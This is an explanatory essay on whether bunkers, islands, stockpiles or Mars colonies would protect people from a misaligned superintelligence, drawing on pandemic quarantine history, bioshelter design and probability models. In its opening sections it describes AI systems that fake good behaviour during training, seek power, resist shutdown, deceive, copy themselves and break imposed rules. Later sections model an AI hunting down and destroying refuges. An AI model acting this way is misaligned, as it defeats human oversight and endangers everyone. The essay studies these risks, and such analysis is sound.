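# Do Mars colonies, bunkers or stockpiles protect against a misaligned superintelligence?

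## What people propose to survive with, and what they would have to survive

Some people who fear a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) hope to live through it in a refuge, meaning any place meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe, such as a bunker, an island, a submarine or a space settlement. Refuges could range from a sealed room where a family has three years of food to a town on Mars. If an AI system took control of the Earth and everyone in both places survived the first day, what would happen to them after that?

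Henry, a pseudonymous AI researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Rob Price of Business Insider that he puts the chance that AI will threaten human survival within a few years at about 50%. Huxiu's Chinese translation of Price's report, *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), gives his method for building a bioshelter, a sealed space that holds filtered air at higher pressure than the air outside, so that any leak blows outward and germs stay out. He starts with an indoor grow tent, stacks several HEPA filters (which catch very fine particles) in front of the air intake, and fills the rest with food and water. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including food. There is no town on Mars, but the rocket entrepreneur Elon Musk has long promoted one as insurance against human extinction.

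### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and invention. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban and has more than 71,000 signatures, uses a similar definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, and calls superintelligence a theoretical possibility for now.

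An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a different goal that looked like the intended one during training. The worry is that a far more powerful system could go wrong in the same way, and it would not need malice to harm people. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric engineer who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

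In an AI takeover, AI systems actively take lasting control of the world against human wishes. Much official writing, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), uses the wider term "loss of control", which can also include people passively handing decisions over to machines.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues lay out the usual reasons to expect a misaligned superintelligence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). People are bad at stating exactly what they want, so a powerful system may well end up with a slightly wrong goal. Whatever the goal is, the system will do better at it if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. AI that improves AI could then far surpass people in a short time. By the time its makers notice the error and try to shut it down, the system has a reason to stop them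 and perhaps the means. It might also have hidden the problem until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a misaligned AI could fake good behaviour during training and seek power later.

Doubters reject different steps of this argument. Some hold that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Against that sort of hope, Rendall and colleagues argue that a system could recognise what is right and still not act on it. That seems correct, but it shows only that indifference is possible.

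Experiments have not settled whether an AI could take over. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits that would help an AI escape control, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of the odds. Their evidence stops with models from mid-2025, and Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. AI researchers are split. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 of them in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad. The possibility of a takeover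 is therefore disputed, and the question here is whether a refuge would help if one happened.

### Four kinds of measure

*Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* sorts responses into Plan A, preventing the catastrophe, and Plan B, surviving it. Stockpiles, bunkers, remote places and settlements off Earth all belong to Plan B, but they supply different things.

A household stockpile lets people wait out a disruption. PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026), an article on an American opinion site, reports that Britain asks homes to keep three days of food and nine litres of bottled water, and that it is one of 33 countries with emergency advice for households. Three days is long enough for engineers to restore running water or for lorries to reach the shops again. Henry's three years of food would last 365 times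 as long, and Henry's plan also includes clean air. Both stockpiles eventually run out, so either plan works only if the world outside becomes livable first.

Bunkers add physical protection. Switzerland has about 360,000 underground shelters with room for more than nine million people, according to Science Focus' *Most doomsday preppers have it wrong*. They were designed for nuclear war. A 1978 Swiss law required home builders either to include a shelter that could withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away or to pay a fee, as Beckstead (2015) explains in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* The communal bunkers he describes held four and a half months of food. Private firms also sell shelters. The Independent reports that prices at Atlas Survival Shelters start at $20,000 and that its more elaborate models can supply filtered air for 30 days. Radius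 Engineering advertised shelters that would keep 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. Some heads of technology companies own shelters or remote land, as Harrison Dupré (2025) reports in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*.

People who stay underground for a long time, unlike those who stay briefly, have to produce their own food and remove the heat that they and their machines give off. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* suggests removing the heat with networks of pipes, or by choosing sites near running groundwater or in ice. It also proposes making food by chemical synthesis, since a refuge cut off from the surface has no farmland.

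Remote refuges rely on distance for protection, and the good ones also supply food. Beckstead counts more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who already live without modern technology and would not be affected by the loss of a power grid. An American nuclear submarine can isolate over 100 people underwater for more than 90 days before it needs a port. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* discusses combining these options by basing a submarine at an island and digging bunkers there.

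A settlement on Mars or the Moon would be the most distant refuge, but it would have the fewest other advantages. Its people would have to make their own air, water, food and energy, and the spare parts for the machines that make them. A refuge is self-sufficient if it can do all this indefinitely without supplies, parts or people from outside. An uncontacted people in a forest is already close to self-sufficient. A space settlement would take time to become so, and if shipments from Earth ended before then, the settlers would survive only until their supplies ran out, much like Henry.

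### Four meanings of "protect"

Someone who buys a bunker and someone who campaigns for a Mars colony may both say their refuge protects people from AI, but they probably mean different things.

The buyer most likely means that he and his family will live longer than they otherwise would. Henry's tent could do that for a few people, even if it did nothing for anyone else.

The campaigner is thinking about the species and wants some group, somewhere, to outlive the event, so the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction matters. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave survivors. Studies set different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Extinction is the death of every human, including those in refuges, so one surviving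 village would prevent it, at least for a while.

Then the survivors have to rebuild. Mount Weather, an American government bunker from the Cold War, began as an all-male facility, so its occupants might have outlived a nuclear war and still left no descendants. The number of people needed is uncertain. Beckstead quotes an argument by Jason Matheny that 100 could be enough, because fewer than 100 founders originally settled the Americas and Polynesia, though Matheny allowed thousands of years for them to repopulate the Earth. Beckstead treats a refuge as useful only if the catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not. That last condition is hard to meet if even a tenth of humanity is alive on the surface, because those survivors would include vastly more farmers and engineers than any bunker could hold.

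The most demanding meaning is that humans keep control of their future. Gorillas are alive, but people decide what happens to their forests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), count a future in which humans have lost control or been shut out of flourishing lives as a catastrophe, alongside extinction. A colony that an AI left alone or kept as a curiosity would satisfy every earlier meaning but not this one.

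Each of these meanings is mostly harder to satisfy than the one before it, but the order isn't strict. A Mars town might keep the species alive without helping a family in Ohio. A pandemic could kill that family without reducing humanity's control over its own future.

### Three threats

Survival also depends on the kind of threat. A pandemic that no one is directing is a hazard, meaning a danger that does not choose its targets or react to defences. This is true even if someone designed the germ to be lethal, because once loose it spreads by contact or through the air and does not seek out people who have avoided both. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic causing extinction mainly by itself, and reports more concern about engineered ones.

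Several kinds of AI-related disaster fall short of takeover. Criminals or states might use AI to make a weapon. Swoboda and colleagues mention a drug-design system that researchers easily turned to generating thousands of potential chemical weapons. AI might help attackers shut down power and water, or push a military crisis into war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that people lose control of ordinary institutions without any AI gaining it, because AI makes the world so much more varied and unpredictable that existing systems stop working. An AI could also escape control for weeks or months before people regained it. Many could die in any of these cases, but humans would still be running things afterwards, possibly in a much poorer world.

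Colonies, bunkers and stockpiles would not protect people in a takeover by a superintelligence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. Losing control irreversibly does not have to mean extinction, and could instead lead to a permanent future in which people no longer matter. But a superintelligence that controlled the world would be an opponent with goals, able to look for its targets and change its methods when defences worked.

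The same germ could appear under all three threats. If it leaks from a laboratory, Henry's filters have to stop it. If a small group makes it with a chatbot's help and releases it, the filters have to do the same thing, and AI's role makes no difference inside the tent. If a superintelligence releases it during a takeover, the filters may work perfectly, but Henry then has to survive whatever comes next, which his tent was not built for.

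Supporters of refuges have often been careful about which risks they claim refuges protect against. Linch, in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, recommends them against "non-agentic sources" of risk, meaning dangers without aims of their own. Beckstead classes both runaway AI and alien invasion as "overkill" and gives the pair two sentences, saying that such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. He may well be right, but he doesn't argue for this claim or address what happens if the AI has no reason to destroy them.

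Whether a refuge protects anyone therefore depends on the answers to twelve questions, and those answers can differ for a stockpile, a bunker, an island and a Mars colony.

| What "protect" means | Pandemic with no mind behind it | AI-related disaster short of takeover | Takeover by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person lives longer | ? | ? | ? |
| Some group outlives the event | ? | ? | ? |
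| Survivors rebuild | ? | ? | ? |
| Humans keep control of their future | ? | ? | ? |

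## When isolation and filtered air have kept people alive in pandemics

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, according to *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*. It reached almost every inhabited part of the South Pacific, but some islands years later than others, because their governments treated arriving ships differently. This is the closest thing history offers to an experiment on refuges, though an unplanned one.

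### The two Samoas and their neighbours

On 23 November 1918 American Samoa began to hold every arriving ship for five days before anyone could land. Influenza did not arrive until 1920, and the authorities recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost between 19% and 22% of its people, the highest recorded death rate of any country or territory in that pandemic. At the same rate American Samoa would have lost at least 1,500 people.

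McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared the two Samoas with other jurisdictions in the region. They searched medical databases and government archives and found records of border policy for 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions. Four places had strict quarantine, which they defined as officials watching all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anybody ashore. The table gives death rates for these four places and six others.

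| Place | Policy towards arriving ships | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia on departing ships | under 10 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
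| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Western Samoa | None | 190 to 220 |

The strict quarantines clearly delayed the virus, by months in Australia and by more than two years in New Caledonia. It is harder to work out how many lives they saved. New Zealand left its ports open and still had a death rate about 25 times lower than Western Samoa's, so something other than quarantine made a large difference. Western Samoa was short of food and medical help. McLeod and colleagues could not adjust for poverty, crowding or earlier immunity, because the records were too thin. The gap in death rates between the two Samoas therefore probably overstates the effect of holding ships at anchor for five days.

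The virus may also have become milder while the islands were isolated. Tasmania's chief health officer thought so when influenza reached the island in August 1919, though McLeod and colleagues found no good data to confirm it. If he was right, the islanders had some luck that people sheltering from a different germ could not count on.

Fiji and Tahiti failed to keep the virus out because they let passengers who seemed healthy go straight ashore. Many other governments tried to stop ships that year, and most failed too, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons. Either the virus was already in the country when they started, or infected people without symptoms got through. Britain and South Africa dismissed the idea as impractical.

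Slow travel helped the places that succeeded. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains that ships were often at sea long enough for an outbreak on board to end before they reached port. Officials could also make ships anchor offshore. In Australia, officials took the temperature of everyone in quarantine at least once a day and sent anyone above 37.2°C to hospital for observation. Air travel has removed most of the advantage of slow travel. By 2009, commercial flights served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* calls timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them.

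Influenza eventually reached all four places with strict quarantine. In the South Pacific, only Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa Islands had no reported arrival. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* reports that smaller communities elsewhere also avoided infection, including Yerba Buena, an island off San Francisco, and parts of Iceland.

### Island states during COVID-19

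Before 2020, the World Health Organization advised that cutting off travel could delay a disease's arrival in a country but was unlikely to keep it out, and could be very expensive. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* describes this advice and argues that islands might still reasonably try to keep out a sufficiently lethal germ. Many islands cut off travel in 2020 to try to keep COVID-19 out.

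*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict, in 193 countries over 2020 and 2021, adjusting for the age of each population. The 48 island states averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the other 145 countries averaged 194.3. The governments of Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan had openly aimed to keep the virus out or eliminate it. Those five averaged −2.1, slightly fewer deaths than predicted, compared with 166.5 for everyone else.

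Closed borders explain only part of this. Among islands that fully closed, longer closures went with fewer deaths, but there was no such pattern on the continents. When Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption in the 19 islands with data, the effect of closure shrank to about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Islands that never fully closed averaged 27.5 excess deaths per 100,000, fewer than those that closed. Two of them, Barbados and Iceland, ended 2021 with fewer deaths than expected. Honest and competent government may have protected people as much as being on an island did.

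Australia and New Zealand quarantined every arriving traveller in a guarded facility for 14 days, but the virus still escaped several times in both countries. They got through these escapes because they could test people, trace contacts and lock down a city for a few weeks. A family in a sealed tent has no such backup, so one infected person inside is enough to defeat the isolation.

A refuge from disease can be large and have land borders. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examined China and Western Australia. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people since the pandemic began, while New South Wales, another Australian state, had recorded about 8,000. In China, which borders 14 countries by land, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents after two people brought the virus in from Myanmar. Outside observers doubted China's death counts,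 and both studies end before the country dropped its restrictions in December 2022, so neither covers the deaths that followed.

Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, from open ones, which keep trading and accept that some infections will get in. They favour open refuges for most pandemics because a place that still exchanges goods and knowledge can help everyone else. They add that a disaster that left China more or less unharmed would almost certainly not end civilisation. Survivors in a refuge of that size could rebuild, which a hundred people in a bunker would struggle to do.

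New Zealand kept its border at the strictest setting for 709 days, until February 2022. Its cumulative excess deaths stayed below zero until April 2023, more than a year after it reopened. Vaccination had begun in February 2021, so most New Zealanders were able to gain some immunity before the virus spread widely. Without a vaccine, the closure might have done little more than postpone the deaths.

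### Which islands would do best

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, tried to work out which countries should prepare to serve as refuges by comparing the location, population, resources and society of 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Australia ranked first, New Zealand was a close second and Iceland was third. The rest scored much lower, including rich islands such as Japan and Malta. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, repeated the comparison by combining 14 published indices into a score from 0 to 1. The same three countries led, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

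Scores like these depend on which indices are included and how they are weighted. The first ranking also left out how fast a government could close its borders, which determined almost the whole outcome in 1918. The field is small, and Boyd, Wilson and Baker worked in various combinations on the 1918 study, the COVID-19 comparison and the rankings, so the agreement between these results is not quite independent confirmation.

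A broader review, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion, though Boyd co-wrote it too. It drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, loss of electrical power and pandemics. Australia did well against the widest range of disasters, but no place did well against all of them. Remote places tend to lack industry and depend on trade. New Zealand can shut its ports easily, but its industrial base is small, and it would soon be affected if the rest of the world stopped exporting medicines and machine parts.

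### Masks that filter in both directions

In an August 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie described a plan to protect people where they are, since most do not live on an island that can close its ports. Snyder-Beattie runs biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The four "pillars" of his plan are respirators, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatment. In the plan, masks and clean rooms keep people alive and power stations running while scientists develop a vaccine or a drug. He was also recruiting staff for the plan in the interview, and he acknowledged that much of it had worked only in theory.

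He has in mind an elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask with replaceable filters. He says one set of filters lasts six months of continuous wear and that the mask fits about 90% of faces without training. Its protection factor is about 100, meaning that about one particle in 100 gets through.

The mask Snyder-Beattie showed has no outlet valve, so it also filters the air its wearer breathes out. Suppose an infected man breathes out a million particles and his mask stops all but 10,000. If all of those drifted to a woman wearing the same mask, her filters would let 100 through, a 10,000-fold reduction from the original million. An eight-hour shift next to him would expose her to as much virus as three seconds with neither of them masked. If only she wore a mask, the shift would equal nearly five minutes unmasked. Snyder-Beattie thinks a 10,000-fold reduction would stop even measles,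 the most contagious virus known.

If a beard or a bad fit lets in a tenth of the air unfiltered, each mask's protection factor falls to about 10, and the combined factor for the pair falls to about 100. People also have to take masks off to eat. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn his for a full working week.

The masks' main attraction is their price. Snyder-Beattie's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had paid about $50 for his, but Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. Current tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years, which comes to 50 cents per person per year. Buying one for each of roughly 330 million Americans would cost $3.3 billion, or $165 million a year over the life of the masks. He compares this with the roughly $10 billion a year that the United States spends on missile defence. He also said that $50 million would mean no more pandemics in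 Norway, but this exaggerates what the masks can do, because they would protect Norwegians only while worn and would be needed until somebody produced a cure.

Existing stockpiles are a long way from this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the number of essential workers in the United States at about 50 million. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, the common disposable type, enough for about ten days at one mask per worker per day. Reusable masks for the same workers would cost about $500 million at the hoped-for price. As of August 2025, the only large order Snyder-Beattie knew of was from the US Department of Defense. ProEquip, a group his foundation funds, has since begun working towards a stockpile for American essential workers. Whoever stores the masks will also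 have to check that they still work after years on a shelf. Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz (2025) wrote guidance on this for the US government's disease-control agency, *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*.

### How a bioshelter works

Nobody can sleep, eat and wash in a mask for months, so people also need rooms where the air is safe, such as Henry's bioshelter. Laboratories already protect mice bred without working immune systems in a similar way, keeping them behind plastic sheeting and air filters, with staff who are careful about what they touch. Snyder-Beattie, who got the prices from a chatbot, says such a mouse costs about ten times as much as an ordinary one.

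To build a filtered-air shelter, the occupants first choose a room or a tent, then close the gaps around windows, doors and pipes with tape and plastic. They will miss some gaps, but the shelter does not need to be airtight.

Next they fit a fan that pushes outside air in through a HEPA filter, so that air leaks out through the remaining cracks rather than in. Keeping the leaks outward protects the occupants more than a better filter would. A HEPA filter passes about 3 particles in 10,000, so if all the incoming air goes through it, the air inside is about 3,000 times cleaner than the air outside. If 1% of the incoming air enters through a crack instead, the air inside is only about 97 times cleaner, and a second filter would barely change that.

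A shelter's weak point is its door, as an island's was its harbour in 1918. Somebody coming home from work can carry germs in on clothes and skin, so Snyder-Beattie suggests taking clothes off and sterilising them in an improvised airlock before going in. He would rather people moved about less, with power station staff sleeping at the power station. An airlock doesn't stop a person who is already infected but feels well, and Fiji and Tahiti let such people ashore. Anyone joining a shelter late would first have to spend the disease's full incubation period somewhere else.

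How long people can stay in a bioshelter depends on what runs out first. If the power fails, the fan stops and carbon dioxide builds up. A resting adult breathes out roughly 15 litres of it an hour. In a sealed tent of ten cubic metres, one person would raise the level to 3%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in about 20 hours, and two people would do so in about 10. They would then have to open the tent to unfiltered air, so a bioshelter needs backup power as much as it needs filters. Henry's three years of food would be of little use without electricity for the same period. If the power lasts, the next limits are water, medicines and food.

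Snyder-Beattie believes that ordinary houses could supply filtered air in an emergency. About 60% of American homes have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and he thinks people could improvise the filters from fibreglass insulation. He told 80,000 Hours that "someone needs to test it". Some of his colleagues have since made a rough attempt with tape and towels, which cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. They want a method that untrained households can use to get a 1,000-fold reduction for at least a week, but they do not have one yet.

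He also suggests evaporating propylene glycol, the liquid in theatrical fog machines, which kills germs in the air even when there is too little vapour to see. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found reductions of about 10,000-fold. He expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a room with normal air flow, because the vapour drifts out with the air.

### Knowing when to go in, and how to come out

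A filter does not help people who were infected before they switched it on. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it in the 1980s, because infected people usually stay well for eight to ten years. The plan therefore includes detection that does not depend on symptoms. Scientists at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, read the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 US sites and look for anything unfamiliar.

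The project would still detect an outbreak late. In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year it could detect a new germ before 1% of a population was infected, which in the United States is more than three million people. Wiblin pointed out that detecting it at 0.1% would take about ten times as much sequencing, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was a real weakness. People with private bunkers also have trouble knowing when to act, because they would spend much of their life underground if they went in at every rumour of an outbreak, but may already be infected if they wait for proof.

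Leaving isolation safely depends on medicine. Vaccine developers hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of finding a new germ, compared with about a year for COVID-19 vaccines. Snyder-Beattie notes that the Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Even a 100-day vaccine would have missed that wave, which is his main argument for storing masks beforehand. He also does not assume that scientists could produce a vaccine for every germ, as they have been trying to make one for HIV for 40 years.

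### Two senses in which an attacker can have the advantage

Experts often say that attack beats defence in biology. When 80,000 Hours pressed Snyder-Beattie on this, he said the claim conflates two ideas.

One of them concerns cost. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. He estimates that defending against smallpox costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an attack would, and he knows of no other area of national security where the ratio favours the attacker so heavily.

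The other idea is that an attacker will get through no matter how much the defender spends. This was true of missiles for most of the nuclear age, because cities had almost no way to stop them. Snyder-Beattie says it isn't true of germs. A government may have to spend a thousand times more than its enemy, but if it is willing to do so, it could still protect most of its people.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one person is in a box, and an attacker and a defender can each release any substance they like into it. The attacker probably wins, because there are many ways to harm a body and few ways to rescue one. If there are instead ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender may lose that person but can stop the disease by building walls between the other boxes. Real people are spread out like these ten, and it is hard to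 deliver anything physical to all of them.

The argument relies on germs being too small to break a wall and unable to plan a route around one. Germs evolve, but slowly, and Snyder-Beattie expects evolution to favour spreading over killing. The defender loses in the first version of the example, where the attacker can reach into the box. The walls work in the second version because the attacker acts once, at one end, and leaves the rest to the disease.

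He names several ways the plan could still fail because of something other than the germ. People make mistakes, and nobody has rehearsed most of the plan. A war might destroy the power supply just when everyone needed fans, and an AI that released a germ might also send drones or attack computer networks.

### Mirror bacteria and the missing exit

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist, would be the hardest natural test of isolation and filtered air. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so those of people, most other animals and perhaps plants might fail to detect or break down mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then persist in soil, forests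 and livestock. Nearly all the scientists who have considered making one now agree that nobody should.

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release of mirror bacteria would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not more than 80%. That wide range seems reasonable, since nobody can run the experiment. He expects traces of mirror bacteria to end up almost everywhere, though without displacing ordinary bacteria. For people, this would be like living without an immune system. Antibiotics could not make up for it, because people would have to take them every day for life, and all US production, including what farmers give to animals, would cover only about a tenth of the US population.

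Several of these defences are weaker against bacteria that spread from soil. The factor of 10,000 for masks depended on the infected person wearing one too, so only the wearer's own factor of 100 remains. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that 100 would be enough. If it were not, people might have to feed their masks with filtered air from something like a converted vacuum cleaner. Clean rooms, which are a useful extra against influenza, would become essential. A seven-day quarantine at the harbour would slow the bacteria, because travellers carry germs faster than anything else does, but insects and wind could still bring them in.

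The larger difference is that people can't wait out mirror bacteria. American Samoa could reopen because influenza needs people to infect, and the wave outside had passed. Mirror bacteria could multiply without human hosts, so the air outside a shelter might be as dangerous after ten years as in the first week. A vaccine might eventually let people leave, though vaccines against bacteria are generally harder to make than vaccines against viruses. Crops might be dying in the meantime, in which case three years of food would keep people alive for only three years unless others were still growing food indoors and making filters. That would require protected towns with factories and power stations, which no private bunker contains and which are roughly what Snyder-Beattie wants to preserve.

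Mirror bacteria would get into a shelter only by accident, on a boot or through a torn filter. Once the people inside found and taped over the hole, it would stay closed, and the bacteria would have no ability to search for another.

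## Why hiding from an opponent differs from sheltering from a hazard

An opponent that found a patched hole in one shelter could reopen it and then check other shelters for the same weak spot. For this reason, building more shelters, the usual answer to an unreliable one, works much better against hazards than against opponents.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three ways a catastrophe could directly kill everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. It could happen everywhere at once, like a poison that fills the whole atmosphere. People could carry it with them, as they carry a virus. Or someone could deliberately set out to reach everyone. The paper's example is an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Isolation helps least against deliberate pursuit, because a pursuer can anticipate survival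 plans and respond to them.

Even so, they suggest that permanently occupied underground refuges might also help against deliberate attackers, which is more hopeful than Beckstead's brief dismissal of refuges against runaway AI. Neither paper calculates the odds. A small model can't either, but it shows which quantities matter most.

### Twenty refuges and a hazard

All the refuge numbers in this model are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose there are 20 refuges, each with a 20% chance of getting its occupants through a catastrophe, and that what happens at one has no effect on the others. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 1.2%, so at least one group survives about 99% of the time. For N refuges that each survive with probability s, the chance of at least one survivor is:

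1 − (1 − s)^N

Twenty refuges that are each unreliable make a reliable system together, and nobody has to know in advance which will work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build refuges.

However, the refuges may not fail independently. Perhaps all 20 bought the same faulty filter. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats many refuges at once, so that having more of them adds little safety. If such an event has probability c, the chance of at least one survivor becomes:

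(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

With c at 10%, the chance of a survivor drops from 99% to 89%. Building 200 refuges instead of 20 would raise it only to 90%, and no number of extra refuges could take it higher.

Nuclear power stations rely on backup pumps and generators, so their records provide data on how often backups fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at American plants from 1997 to 2020, of which 69 were complete failures. For one category of motor-driven pumps, it estimates that about 1% of failures disable two pumps together. When the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperatures, the estimate is about 3.5%.

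If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, two independent pumps should fail together once in a million. If even 1% of failures come from a cause that the pumps share, both will fail together about once in 100,000 attempts, or ten times as often.

People can easily assume that failures are independent without noticing. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby, 2011) reports that the accepted limits for the reliability and safety of American nuclear weapons rested on this assumption, and extends those limits to weapons that degrade together as they age.

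Common-cause events at nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues now worry about having too few failures to make good estimates. Whatever explains the fall, pumps do not adapt to defeat repairs. People who shelter from a hazard can likewise learn from each failure, but an opponent learns too, and may learn faster than the people hiding from it.

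### Twenty refuges and a searcher

Now suppose an opponent is looking for the refuges, and each year has a probability h of finding and destroying any given one. A refuge then lasts T years with probability (1 − h)^T, and the chance that at least one of N refuges lasts that long is:

1 − [1 − (1 − h)^T]^N

The table gives the results when h is 10% and the opponent finds each refuge separately.

| Years of search | One refuge survives | At least one of 20 survives | At least one of 200 survives |
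|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 12% | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With twenty refuges, at least one is very likely to remain after five years, but the chance falls to 50% after about 32 years. Extra refuges add surprisingly little time. Doubling their number delays that 50% point by less than seven years, and building ten times as many delays it by about 22.

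Better hiding helps more than greater numbers. A single refuge with a 1% yearly chance of discovery has a 37% chance of lasting a century, while the 20 ordinary refuges together have only a 0.05% chance that any survives that long. But better hiding mostly delays discovery. Even at 1% a year, 20 refuges have about a 12% chance that one survives 500 years and less than a 0.1% chance that one survives 1,000. Whether the search ever ends therefore matters most, because a search with any fixed yearly chance of success, however small, eventually finds every refuge.

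Search theory, which the US Navy developed to hunt submarines in the Second World War, has a more careful version of this result. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, considers a searcher that always searches where it believes it is most likely to succeed. If the target stays still, the chance of finding it approaches certainty as the total search effort grows without limit. The proof requires that the target be somewhere the searcher thinks possible, and that the sensor would almost certainly detect the target if pointed at the right place for long enough.

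People could survive if any one of these conditions fails. They might be somewhere the searcher has wrongly ruled out, or under rock that its sensors can never penetrate. The searcher might also lose interest, even gradually, as long as its effort falls quickly enough. For example, if h starts at 10% and halves every decade, the total effort stays finite, and there is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 refuges is never found.

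A superintelligence could work on the first two conditions by reconsidering places it had ruled out and inventing better sensors. It could also search harder. Under the usual assumptions of search theory, ten times the effort achieves in five years what the original effort achieves in 50. That would raise h from 10% to about 65%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 refuges lasted five years would be only 10%. An AI whose industry was growing could therefore reach the results in the table's 50-year row in much less than 50 years.

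Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. They advise spending money where it can most easily halve one of the three. If an opponent searched for a century, having 200 refuges instead of 20 would lower the chance that all of them are gone from 99.95% to 99.5%, which is far short of halving it.

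### Why nobody can look up the yearly risk

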